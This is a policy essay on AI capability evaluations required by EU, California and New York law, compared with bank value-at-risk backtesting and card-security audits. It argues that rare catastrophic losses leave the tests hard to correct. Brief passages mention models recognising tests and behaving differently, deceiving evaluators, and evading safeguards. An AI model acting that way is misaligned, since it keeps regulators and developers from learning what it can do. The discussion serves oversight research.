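# Mandated AI capability evaluations and the loss data they lack

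## What the law requires of AI evaluations, and how losses can correct a test

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. The tests that matter for regulation concern serious harm, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks without human guidance. AI companies began running these tests voluntarily. The European Union and California now require developers of the most advanced models to run them or to publish how they assess the dangers. New York will do so from 1 January 2027, and the US federal government is building a voluntary classified testing scheme. A mandated evaluation is one that a developer must carry out or report under a law or a code that a law recognises.

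Compulsory tests have a history outside AI. Payment-card companies require merchants to pass security audits, and bank supervisors have let banks measure trading risk with value-at-risk models. Both methods lost much of their authority, partly because critics could compare audit results with later thefts of card numbers, and model results with later trading losses. Such comparisons need loss data, meaning records of harm detailed enough to compare with what a test or model predicted. Almost no such data exist for the catastrophes that AI evaluations address, so if a mandated evaluation measures the wrong thing, it is not obvious what would reveal the mistake.

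### Three tests and their predictions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) break a capability evaluation into four steps. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for those dangerous activities, try to get the model to do the tasks, and, if it can, trigger some action such as withholding the model from release. A pass implies a prediction that the model is safe to release, because a model that skilled evaluators could not get to do well on the proxies probably lacks the dangerous ability. This holds only if anyone who can do the dangerous activity can also do the proxy task. If there is another way to do the dangerous activity, the result may be a false pass, in which a dangerous model is cleared.

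The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of security rules that card companies impose by contract on firms that handle card data. At large firms an assessor checks, usually once a year, that controls such as encryption and limits on access are in place, while many smaller firms fill in a questionnaire. Formally, the audit certifies only that the firm met the rules when the assessor checked. Those who rely on it also take it to mean that thieves are much less likely to steal card data from a compliant firm. That prediction isn't quantified, but a breach at a certified firm is evidence against it, even if the auditor can reply that the controls lapsed after the visit.

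Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If L is tomorrow's loss and the confidence level is 99%, VaR is the amount v for which P(L > v) = 0.01. A bank that reports a one-day VaR of $10 million at that level expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred, or about 2.5 days in a year of 250. Each such day is called an exception. A backtest compares past predictions with what happened, in this case by comparing the number of exceptions with the expected 2.5. Twelve exceptions in a year would be strong evidence of a bad model, because an accurate one would very rarely produce so many.

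The value-at-risk model's numerical claim can be checked against the market the next day, while the card audit's looser claim is tested at irregular intervals, when thieves attack. The claim behind an AI evaluation is about what would happen if somebody tried to use the model to cause harm, and perhaps nobody has.

### The legal duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duty. *Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The systemic-risk category currently includes models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to a 2025 explainer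 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Nobody could enforce them until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). In serious cases it can also ask a provider to withdraw a model. The Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", so the first fines may not come soon.

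Article 55 does not name any specific tests, so most of the large developers have signed a code of practice that sets out how to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as voluntary and as an adequate way to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed the part on safety. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission an adequate alternative.

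The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), requires signatories always to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable after adding a safety margin. They can largely choose their own test methods, and the chapter's examples include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (attack by friendly testers) and human uplift studies. CSET points out that providers also decide how much risk is acceptable, though having to write the tiers down in advance makes it harder to change them just before a release.

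The Code sets stricter requirements for the quality of evaluations than for their method. Evaluators must use state-of-the-art elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with tools, extra computing time or further training. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the aim as minimising both weak elicitation and deception by the model. The institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that independent outsiders must also assess the model, unless it is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

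This duty depends heavily on two definitions in the chapter's glossary. "State of the art" means the forefront of research and practice beyond "best practice", which is whatever developers of such models accept as the best way to assess risk. The duty therefore changes as the field does, without any amendment to the law, but a mistake shared by the whole field would be hard to tell from compliance. "External validity" is the quality that lets a test result stand in for a model's behaviour outside the test. Developers may demonstrate it by documenting the test environment, including how varied it is and how it differs from real conditions. This documentation is useful, but it only describes the test. Measuring predictive validity, meaning how well a test's results predict the real outcome they are meant to inform us about, would require comparing those results with outcomes.

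The European revision clauses are the most developed of any regime. A signatory must reassess its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework inadequate. For its most capable models, it must generally send the AI Office an updated report every six months. Serious incidents and near misses can trigger an earlier update, as can any development that materially undermines the external validity of the evaluations, so there is a formal way to act on evidence that a test is flawed. Samwald and colleagues also include something close to a backtest, since the safety margin must take account of the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". But none of the chapter's ten commitments obliges anyone to compile that history, and a developer may express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", which hardly any event could contradict. The only forecast a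 developer must always make in checkable form is when it expects its models to reach the next tier, which is a forecast of capability rather than harm.

One provision goes further and treats a lack of known problems as evidence that a model is safe. A developer may use a model as a safe reference if it was on the market before the Code came out, the developer knows enough about how it works, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new model can then count as "similarly safe" and skip the external evaluation if it scores no higher on light benchmarks and does not differ in a way that adds risk. It can do so even if it shares risks that nobody noticed in the old model.

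California's *SB 53* (2025) relies on disclosure. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, follow it, and release summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model. The statute prescribes no tests or capability thresholds, but it defines the outcome at issue as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, by one of several routes such as help with a weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack.

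Developers must review their California frameworks at least yearly and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year, but only to three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Nobody is responsible for checking whether the assessments work. The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so an honest evaluation that reaches a wrong answer is lawful.

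The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act dropped a requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the act into line with California's law. The New York State Senate's text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds and assessments, but still lets them choose the tests. The act differs from California's law in who can change the requirements later. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the act, including further reporting requirements,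 and from 2028 its annual report can recommend changes to any part of the statute. It is unclear whether the office could also prescribe an evaluation method, since the text's examples of possible rules all concern information that developers would hand over or publish.

At federal level, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, goes furthest towards specifying a test. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models cross the threshold. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form"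 but stresses how much institutional machinery it creates. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the standards were still classified in August. Officials can revise a classified benchmark at any time, which makes this the easiest of the four regimes to correct quickly, but outsiders cannot check the benchmark against later events.

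### From a test score to a harm

Several steps separate a test score from actual harm, and a mistake can enter at any of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a template framework that companies can adapt to the European code. Its sample of an unacceptable tier for cyber-attacks is a model that can by itself carry out attacks of the sophistication and scale typical of states, at no more than about the cost of hiring people to do the same. A company that adopts this tier relies on the following steps.

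1. Score. Evaluators set the model hacking exercises and record how many it completes. This is fully observable, and under the Code the AI Office receives the results along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The score may still be too low, because the evaluators elicited poorly or because of evaluation awareness: a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.
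2. Capability threshold. The company judges whether the score means that the model has reached the tier. The outcome here is observable in one direction only. If someone later gets the model to do what the evaluators could not, the false pass comes to light. If nobody does, the model may be incapable or merely unexplored.
3. Safeguard. A model at or near the threshold gets protections such as refusals, filters or restricted access. Testers can attack these and record what gets through, so this link is observable as well.
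4. Misuse or failure. Somebody has to want to mount an attack, choose this model and get past its safeguards, or else the model has to act harmfully unprompted. Companies see part of this in the traffic on their own servers. They do not see what people do with models they have downloaded, and a careful attacker can look much like a legitimate security tester.
5. Harm. Great damage is hard to miss, but the model's part in it may stay hidden, and damage on the scale of California's definition is rare or has yet to happen.

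Evaluators can therefore produce evidence on demand about scores and safeguards, near the top of the chain, but the laws exist because of the harm at the bottom. There is a further difficulty in the middle. If a company responds to a test's warning with safeguards that work, they prevent the event that would have shown the warning to be right. No such event follows a false alarm either, so the two cases look the same. After a model passes, a year without incident could mean that it is harmless, or that it is dangerous but nobody tried to misuse it. Banks did not have this problem with value-at-risk, because prices moved every day whatever the model had predicted.

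### The argument and its weak points

The case for worry about mandated evaluations can be set out in premises.

1. Card-security audits and value-at-risk models made predictions that recorded losses could contradict.
2. Losses did contradict them, and this did much to expose their faults.
3. The harms that mandated AI evaluations chiefly concern are so rare, or so poorly observed, that losses will seldom contradict an evaluation.
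4. No other evidence does the same work.
5. So a wrong evaluation method can persist, and a legal mandate can keep it in use.

This conclusion holds however good today's evaluations are, because errors in them would not become apparent on their own. There is some reason to suspect errors. CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, and even those tests appeared to lack validity. Barnett and Thiergart add that forecasts of future models' abilities have no track record, and that there may be too few generations of models to build one before the dangerous ones arrive.

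Someone who doubts the history will dispute the second premise, arguing that supervisors, academic critics and rival methods did most of the correcting and that spectacular losses mainly drew attention to them. If so, the lack of loss data in AI evaluations matters less than it seems, and the concern is whether the evaluations have critics with access and standing. This view has to explain why people ignored critics before a loss and listened to them after it.

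Another reply is that AI already does enough harm for people to learn from. California's legislature comes close to this position in its statute's opening findings, reasoning that incident reports let the government monitor and respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. New York's legislature adopted a similar finding. Frequent harms can correct tests for those same harms, but a thousand cases of AI-assisted fraud may not reveal much about a test for help with biological weapons, which involve different skills, safeguards and people.

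The most important reply denies the fourth premise and holds that other evidence can substitute for losses. The drafters of the European code evidently hope it can, since they have developers draw on near misses, uplift studies and outside evaluators. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused none, or far less than it might have. Safety engineers also study precursors, events that complete part of a known path to an accident. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Evaluators can themselves be tested with held-out tests, whose content they have not seen and could not prepare for, or with planted faults, known defects that someone inserts to see whether the evaluators find them.

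Barnett and Thiergart are less hopeful. They would have developers publish and justify the assumptions behind each evaluation for outside experts to review, and would halt development where the justification fails. They think many of the assumptions cannot be justified at present, especially for models that act on their own, which might find a way to cause harm that requires no skill at the proxy tasks. Their objection also applies to the substitutes for loss data. An uplift trial can correct the inference from score to real ability, and a planted fault can catch a careless evaluator, but both work only for dangers that somebody has already thought of. Bank losses did not have this limit, because an exception still counted when the loss arose in a way nobody had modelled.

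## Bank trading losses and the failure of value-at-risk

Value-at-risk had the best chance of being corrected by losses of any compulsory test outside AI, because it could be checked against them daily. Supervisors began to require that check in the late 1990s. The large banks' models still looked safe for years, then failed at the same time in the financial crisis that began in 2007.

In April 1993 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards national authorities put into law, proposed a standard formula for the capital that banks must hold against trading losses. Capital here is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer. Many banks asked to use their own models instead, saying that these measured the risk far more accurately and that running two systems side by side would be costly. In January 1996 the Committee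 agreed to let banks use either the formula or their own models.

### How a bank calculates the number

Formally, value-at-risk is a quantile, the point in a distribution below which a given share of outcomes falls. Let F_t be the distribution of tomorrow's loss, given what the bank knows at the end of day t. Then

VaR_t = F_t⁻¹(0.99).

Nobody knows F_t. A large bank's trading results depend on several thousand prices and interest rates, and the bank has to estimate how they might all move together by the next evening.

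Banks most commonly estimate value-at-risk by historical simulation, according to *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014). Suppose a bank has 500 days of market history. It calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost under each day's price changes, ranks the results, and reports the fifth-worst loss, because 1% of 500 is five.

This method needs no theory of how shares, bonds and currencies move together, since each past day records how they actually did. It assumes that tomorrow will resemble a day drawn at random from the window. A quiet day two years ago counts as much as yesterday, so when markets become volatile, the estimate rises only as new large losses displace old ones near the bottom of the ranking. The banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied used windows of one to five years, averaging about three, and their market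 data was on average about a month out of date.

### The 1996 backtest

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set the rules for checking these models. Each quarter, the bank counts the exceptions over its last 250 or so trading days. The count determines a multiplier, k, which starts at 3 and can rise to 4. Roughly speaking, the bank must hold k times its average ten-day value-at-risk in capital. A bank with a one-day figure of $10 million would usually multiply it by the square root of ten to get a ten-day figure of about $32 million. It would then need about $95 million of capital when k is 3 and $126 million when k is 4.

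If the model is correct and one day's result does not affect the next, the number of exceptions X follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(250, x) × 0.01^x × 0.99^(250 − x),

where C(250, x) is the number of ways to choose x days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions at all is 0.99^250, or 8.1%, and adding up the terms from zero to four gives 89.2%. A correct model will therefore have five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years through bad luck alone. For a model that understates risk so that losses exceed its figure on 3% of days, 0.03 replaces 0.01 in the formula. That model averages 7.5 exceptions a year instead of 2.5, yet in 12.8% of years it will have four or fewer.

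No single cut-off makes both errors rare, so the Committee created three zones. The table gives the chance that a model falls in each zone, using the Committee's binomial figures.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier k | Correct model (1% of days) | True rate 2% | True rate 3% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.40–3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
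| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

In the yellow zone, the multiplier normally goes up unless the bank shows that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is close to automatic, and the supervisor can withdraw permission to use the model. The test catches terrible models but often misses mediocre ones. A model with twice the proper rate of exceptions still passes in 44% of years. Even a true rate of 3% is a serious fault, because if results follow a normal distribution, the correct value-at-risk figure would be nearly 25% higher than the one the bank reports.

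The Committee openly acknowledged these limits. It also listed innocent reasons for an exception, including that markets may start to behave differently from the past data in the model. "No value-at-risk model will be immune from this type of problem", it wrote, and it let supervisors excuse even a red-zone count in extraordinary circumstances, after a major shift in markets. The Committee had therefore described the failure of 2007 eleven years before it happened, though it could not say how bad the failure would be.

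### Too few exceptions, then far too many

O'Brien and Szerszen, two economists at the Federal Reserve, had confidential daily figures for five large US banks from the early 2000s into the crisis. They split the data at June 2007, when the market for mortgage-backed securities began to collapse. Before then, two of the four banks with enough history never lost more in a day than their value-at-risk, and the other two did so on 0.1% and 0.4% of days. The banks' value-at-risk was roughly twice the loss they actually exceeded on 1% of days, so they were overstating their risk.

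From June 2007, the five banks had exceptions on between 2.7% and 10% of days. At the two worst performers, average value-at-risk was no more than 30% of the loss exceeded on only 1% of days. One of the two had a one-day loss that exceeded the prediction by about 38 times its average value-at-risk for the period, which counts as a single exception in the backtest.

Almost all the exceptions fell in the crisis, and O'Brien and Szerszen rejected, for every bank, the hypothesis that exceptions were independent of one another. Such clustering can threaten a bank's survival, because capital that would cover a dozen bad days spread over five years may not cover them in one autumn. A supervisor who looked only at the long-run average would have found little wrong, because over the whole period the exception rates of four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%.

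They traced the problem to how slowly value-at-risk changed. The size of banks' daily profits and losses varied mostly within a quarter, while value-at-risk varied mostly over longer periods. For comparison, they fitted a GARCH model, a standard statistical method in which forecast volatility jumps as soon as large gains or losses appear. The model used only a bank's past trading results, with no information about its positions. It still had too many exceptions in the crisis, but it had fewer than the banks' own models, and its exceptions did not cluster. However, it overreacted after very large one-day losses.

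A 2002 paper by Berkowitz and O'Brien had reported similar results for six large US banks between 1998 and 2000. According to O'Brien and Szerszen, it found that the banks' models were cautious in normal times, that exceptions clustered after Russia's default in August 1998, and that a simple GARCH model did at least as well as the banks' models.

### Did banks shade the numbers?

Slow models can understate risk without any intent to mislead. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks also under-report it deliberately, using 497 quarterly observations from the public filings of 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. With about 63 trading days in a quarter, a correct model should produce 0.63 exceptions per quarter on average. The average for 2002 to 2013 was close to that, at 0.54, but it varied widely within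 the period, from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013.

A bank that understates its value-at-risk saves capital immediately and is penalized only later, if losses reveal the understatement. By then it may be able to raise money more cheaply. The temptation to understate should therefore be strongest when a bank is short of equity. Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's equity ratio was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter, an increase of more than twice the sample average.

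Their use of exceptions as the outcome helps distinguish underreporting risk from taking more of it. A weak bank may well gamble, but a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher value-at-risk, which leaves exceptions at one day in a hundred. An honest bank with a sound model should therefore show no link between equity and exceptions. The regression also includes fixed effects, which are separate adjustments for each bank and each quarter. The bank adjustments remove lasting differences in modelling skill, and the quarterly ones remove shocks that hit every bank at once, such as the panic of late 2008.

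These controls leave one innocent explanation. A bank that was unusually unprepared for the crisis might have lost equity and kept running a bad model without intending to mislead. Begley and colleagues use the zones to address this possibility. A bank in the green zone has a strong reason to stay there, because the yellow zone brings closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank already heading for the yellow zone will face much of that penalty anyway, so it has less to lose by under-reporting. The incentive to under-report therefore changes sharply at the boundary, while model quality should change only gradually.

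Banks with three or fewer exceptions over the previous three quarters averaged 0.28 in the next quarter, while those with four to eight averaged 2.38. Limiting the comparison to banks with between two and seven exceptions left a similar gap, 0.50 against 2.48.

This is suggestive, but the yellow group contains only 24 observations. Exceptions also cluster, so a bank that has just had several is more likely to be in a turbulent period, and the raw gap probably overstates the effect of incentives. The supporting patterns are stronger evidence. The link between low equity and exceptions was stronger at banks with large trading businesses, which had more capital to save, and after a fall in the bank's share price, when new capital is expensive. Reported value-at-risk also responded less to recent market volatility when a bank's equity was low, which may be how managers used their discretion.

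Some banks probably did understate their risk deliberately. Begley and colleagues estimate, on simplifying assumptions, that a bank with equity one standard deviation lower under-reported its risk by about 20%. How much of the crisis failure this explains is unclear, because three-year windows would have produced many of the exceptions even at banks that reported honestly. The researchers detected the under-reporting by comparing every reported number with a loss. This is worrying for AI evaluations, which lack such loss data and where developers also largely choose their own methods.

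### Which profits count

The backtest had another weakness, which banks could benefit from without changing their models. Value-at-risk is calculated for a portfolio that stays fixed from one evening to the next, but the profit a trading division books also includes client fees and commissions, and gains and losses on positions opened and closed during the day. Suppose value-at-risk is $10 million, last night's positions lose $12 million, and the desk earns $3 million in fees. The booked loss is $9 million, so the backtest does not count a real exception. Trading during the day can also create exceptions that are not caused by flaws in the model, because it makes results more volatile.

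The Basel Committee discussed this "contamination" in 1996 and urged banks to develop the ability to test against both kinds of profit. For *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) read 714 annual reports for 2005 to 2008 from 189 of the world's largest commercial banks. Fewer than 6% of the banks said that they tested their models on uncontaminated data. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the researchers assumed that a bank included fees and intraday revenue unless its reports said otherwise.

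Banks that used clean data reported an average of 6.12 exceptions a year, compared with 2.14 for banks that counted both fees and intraday revenue. They left the green zone in 23.5% of cases, compared with 10.8% for the other group. Frésard and colleagues calculate that using clean data would raise the average bank's capital requirement for market risk by about 17%, by moving k from 3 to 3.5. The two groups differ in other ways, and the clean-data group included more of the very largest banks, but the difference in exceptions remained after adjustments for size, trading activity, country and year.

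The Spanish bank La Caixa allows a more direct comparison, because it published results on both clean and contaminated data for the same portfolio. In 2007 it had eight exceptions on clean data and three on contaminated data. In 2008 it had five on clean data and nine on contaminated data, as volatile intraday trading outweighed the fees. Frésard and colleagues found the same two effects in simulations of a model that was correct by construction. On clean data, the model was in the green zone 89.2% of the time. Adding fees worth a tenth of a standard deviation of daily profit raised that to 95.8%, while adding 20% to the variance cut it to 44.9%.

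Even with a new result every day, someone had to decide what counted as a loss. For years banks usually included fees in the daily result, which made the models look better. Including fees also explains some of the caution that O'Brien and Szerszen found in the models before the crisis. US regulators proposed in 2006 to exclude fees from the backtest. Most of the leading US banks agreed that this made more sense, but objected that it would be extremely burdensome. The exclusion took effect in 2013.

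### What replaced value-at-risk

In July 2009, the Basel Committee made the first repair by adding a second figure, stressed value-at-risk. The bank runs the same calculation on its current positions, but with market data from a twelve-month period of severe stress, and holds capital against both figures. This deals with the problem of using data only from a calm period, but it helps less if the next crisis hits different markets from the last.

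The larger change was to a measure called expected shortfall, the average loss on the days when the loss exceeds value-at-risk:

ES = E[L | L > VaR].

Two portfolios can have the same value-at-risk of $10 million even if one loses about $11 million on its bad days and the other about $200 million. Their expected shortfalls, however, would differ. The Committee adopted expected shortfall in a new market-risk standard, which Management Solutions' *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016) dates to January 2016. The standard came out of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, and bankers still call it FRTB. It requires banks to calculate expected shortfall at the 97.5% level and calibrate it to a period of stress.

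Expected shortfall describes the danger better than value-at-risk but is harder to check. Every trading day can be used to test value-at-risk, because each day either is or isn't an exception. At the 97.5% level, only about six days a year provide data on the average size of an extreme loss, and that average can depend heavily on one of them. O'Brien and Szerszen's estimates of expected shortfall for the banks they studied were reasonably close to the actual average in the calm years and well below it in the crisis. The Basel standard still backtests models by counting value-at-risk exceptions.

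Nearly eleven years after the Committee adopted it, the new standard is not yet in force in the European Union or the United States. EU banks must keep using the older market-risk rules until 1 January 2027 (A&O Shearman, *Delegated Regulation delaying application date*, 2025). The European Commission had used up its power to postpone the new rules. In June 2026 it adopted a measure that lets them start on that date but softens them for three years, with a multiplier that offsets increases in capital (European Commission, *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, 2026). Its stated reason was that EU banks compete with banks in countries that had delayed the standard. In August, the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) noted that the European Parliament and the Council were still scrutinising the measure.

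US regulators withdrew a 2023 bank capital proposal in March 2026 and issued three new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Bautzer and Wilkes pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) that the new plan had no deadline.

Some banks are giving up on internal models and using the regulators' standard formula, which is roughly what the Committee wanted in 1993. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that the Bank of Montreal and UBS, which are already subject to the new standard, both chose the formula. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the EU's temporary relief has done little to change banks' minds in Europe. The Commission is working on permanent changes, but *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past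 glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expect reforms along US lines to increase the use of models only slightly, on a limited number of trading desks.

### Whether the losses or the critics did the work

Academic critics had made the theoretical case well before the crisis. In 2001 *An Academic Response to Basel II*, by Jon Danielsson and six co-authors, responded to the Committee's plans for its next set of rules. It argued that statistical risk models gave biased forecasts and, in particular, underestimated the chance that different assets would fall together. It also argued that risk is endogenous, meaning that it depends on what traders do. If many banks sell when measured risk rises, their sales push prices down and measured risk up further, which can turn a fall in prices into a crash. The paper also criticised the Committee for choosing a poor measure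 of risk when better ones existed.

The fault in value-at-risk was known before the losses. Critics had diagnosed it by 2001, academics had already developed expected shortfall, and Berkowitz and O'Brien had published evidence of clustering from real banks. The Committee itself had conceded in 1996 that its test would work poorly when markets changed. But supervisors lacked a reason to act, because the critics were describing conditions that weren't present and large banks had hardly any exceptions. O'Brien and Szerszen note that criticism of banks' models became "vociferous" only during the crisis, and stressed value-at-risk followed within two years.

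The losses also helped separate two of the critics' claims, which would have been hard to do by argument alone. They confirmed the warning that models would understate risk in unstable markets. The evidence for the selling spiral was weaker. Banks' value-at-risk figures moved together in the crisis, but O'Brien and Szerszen found that this was because they all rose slowly over months. The two researchers doubted that such a slow rise could produce the strong feedback the theory predicted.

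On balance, the history supports a weaker version of the premise that losses corrected value-at-risk. Critics knew what was wrong with the measure and what might replace it, but it took large losses to get the rules changed. The best counterexample is the 2006 proposal on fees, which US regulators made before the crisis, with no disaster to cite in its favor, although it took seven years to come into force.

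Exceptions were too rare before June 2007, and this was the one clear warning in the daily data. A correct model would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of producing no exceptions over 1,000 trading days, or about four years. The models were visibly inaccurate, but they erred in the direction that looked safe, and the backtest had no penalty for that.

Data from the calm years could not show how quickly the estimates would rise once volatility did, and another thousand quiet days would have added almost nothing. When the crisis came, the evidence built up fast. A bank with exceptions on 4% of days needs about 125 trading days, or six months, to reach five of them, and a bank with exceptions on 10% of days needs about ten weeks. In both cases, the bank has already taken the losses by then. The only way to learn earlier was to study a previous period of turmoil or simulate one, as bank stress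 tests now do. The months after Russia's default had provided a small sample of such conditions, and Berkowitz and O'Brien published their evidence of clustering in 2002, five years before the crisis began.

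## Card data breaches and the dispute over security audits

No one backtests card-security audits daily, but several of the largest thefts of card data in the United States hit firms that had recently passed an audit. Critics concluded that the audit did not work. The card companies replied that no firm had ever been breached while it was actually compliant.

### How an audit works

American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to maintain a common standard. The council writes the rules and approves the assessors, but it does not inspect merchants. Each card company enforces the standard by fining firms or barring them from its network. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010), the record of a congressional hearing in March 2009, gives both sides' accounts of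 how this worked in practice.

The standard has 12 main requirements, covering areas such as firewalls, encryption, access to data, logging and regular testing. Michael Jones, chief information officer of the craft retailer Michaels Stores, told the hearing that they break down into more than 220 sub-requirements, some of them open to interpretation. One required employees to acknowledge the company's security policy every year. Jones said assessors at different retailers disagreed about whether this applied to all employees, about 40,000 at Michaels, or only to those who handled card payments.

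A large merchant chooses its own "qualified security assessor", a private firm approved by the council, and can hire a different one the next year. This gives assessors a reason to be quick and agreeable. The Star Tribune's *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014) quotes a former employee of Trustwave, the largest assessor, who did about one assessment a week and said that someone on a $100,000 salary could earn another $30,000 to $50,000 a year by turning out as many reports as possible. Other industry veterans told the newspaper that Trustwave sold cheap audits in the hope of selling more lucrative security services later. Trustwave declined to comment. Contracts usually limit an assessor's liability.

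The assessor examines only a sample of the firm's sites, devices and systems, and a pass does not cover the rest. Verizon, itself an assessor, acknowledged this in a report that Digital Transactions quotes. The assessor's report must state when the assessment began and ended. Garrison (2009) wrote in a post to a security mailing list that a breach between those dates would probably cause trouble for the assessor, while one outside them would be the merchant's fault for not staying compliant.

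### Heartland, Hannaford and Target

Heartland Payment Systems, a New Jersey company that processed card payments for merchants, passed a Trustwave audit in April 2008. Thieves began taking its data about two months later, and Heartland disclosed the breach in January 2009. *Heartland breach shows why compliance is not enough* (Vijayan, 2010) reports that the total eventually reached 130 million cards, well above the previous record of 94 million at the retailer TJX. Robert Carr, Heartland's chief executive, insisted that the company had put in place every control the standard required.

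Carr later told the Star Tribune that the audit report was full of "glaring errors" and that the assessors had overlooked an entire data centre. He also thought that even a correct audit would not have stopped the thieves, which is more damaging to the standard. SC Magazine's *Is PCI working?* reported in the week of the disclosure that many experts believed the intruders had read card numbers as the data crossed private lines. The standard required encryption only on public networks. Jones told Congress that Michaels had been asking for three years to send encrypted transactions to the bank, and that the bank's systems still could not accept them.

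The supermarket chain Hannaford was being audited while a breach was under way. Intruders had put malicious software on the servers for every store, where it copied card data as customers paid. On 27 February 2008 Hannaford learned that card numbers from its network were being sold on the black market, and the next day it received its audit certificate.

Target, one of the largest US retailers, passed its audit in September 2013. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the breach from press reports and technical analyses. At least two months before it began, so probably around the time of the audit or earlier, attackers stole a password from a small refrigeration contractor that had access to Target's network for billing. They entered the network on 12 November and had infected most of the store tills by the end of the month.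 Security software raised urgent alerts as they installed the programs that would carry the data out, but Target's staff did not act. The company learned of the theft from the Department of Justice on 12 December. The attackers stole about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers.

The standard required anyone connecting remotely to a payment network to provide a second form of identification besides a password. Target rarely asked this of minor contractors. However, the billing system was not technically part of the payment system, so the rule may not have applied where the attackers came in. They still got from one system to the other, probably because Target had not properly separated them.

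### The claim that no compliant firm was breached

Robert Russo, the council's general manager, told Congress that the council had never found a breached firm to have been fully compliant at the time of the breach. Joseph Majka, Visa's head of fraud investigations, said much the same. Two weeks earlier, Visa's chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, had made the same argument against critics, calling their talk of the standard's demise "dangerous", according to CU Times' *Visa security executive reaffirms support* (2009).

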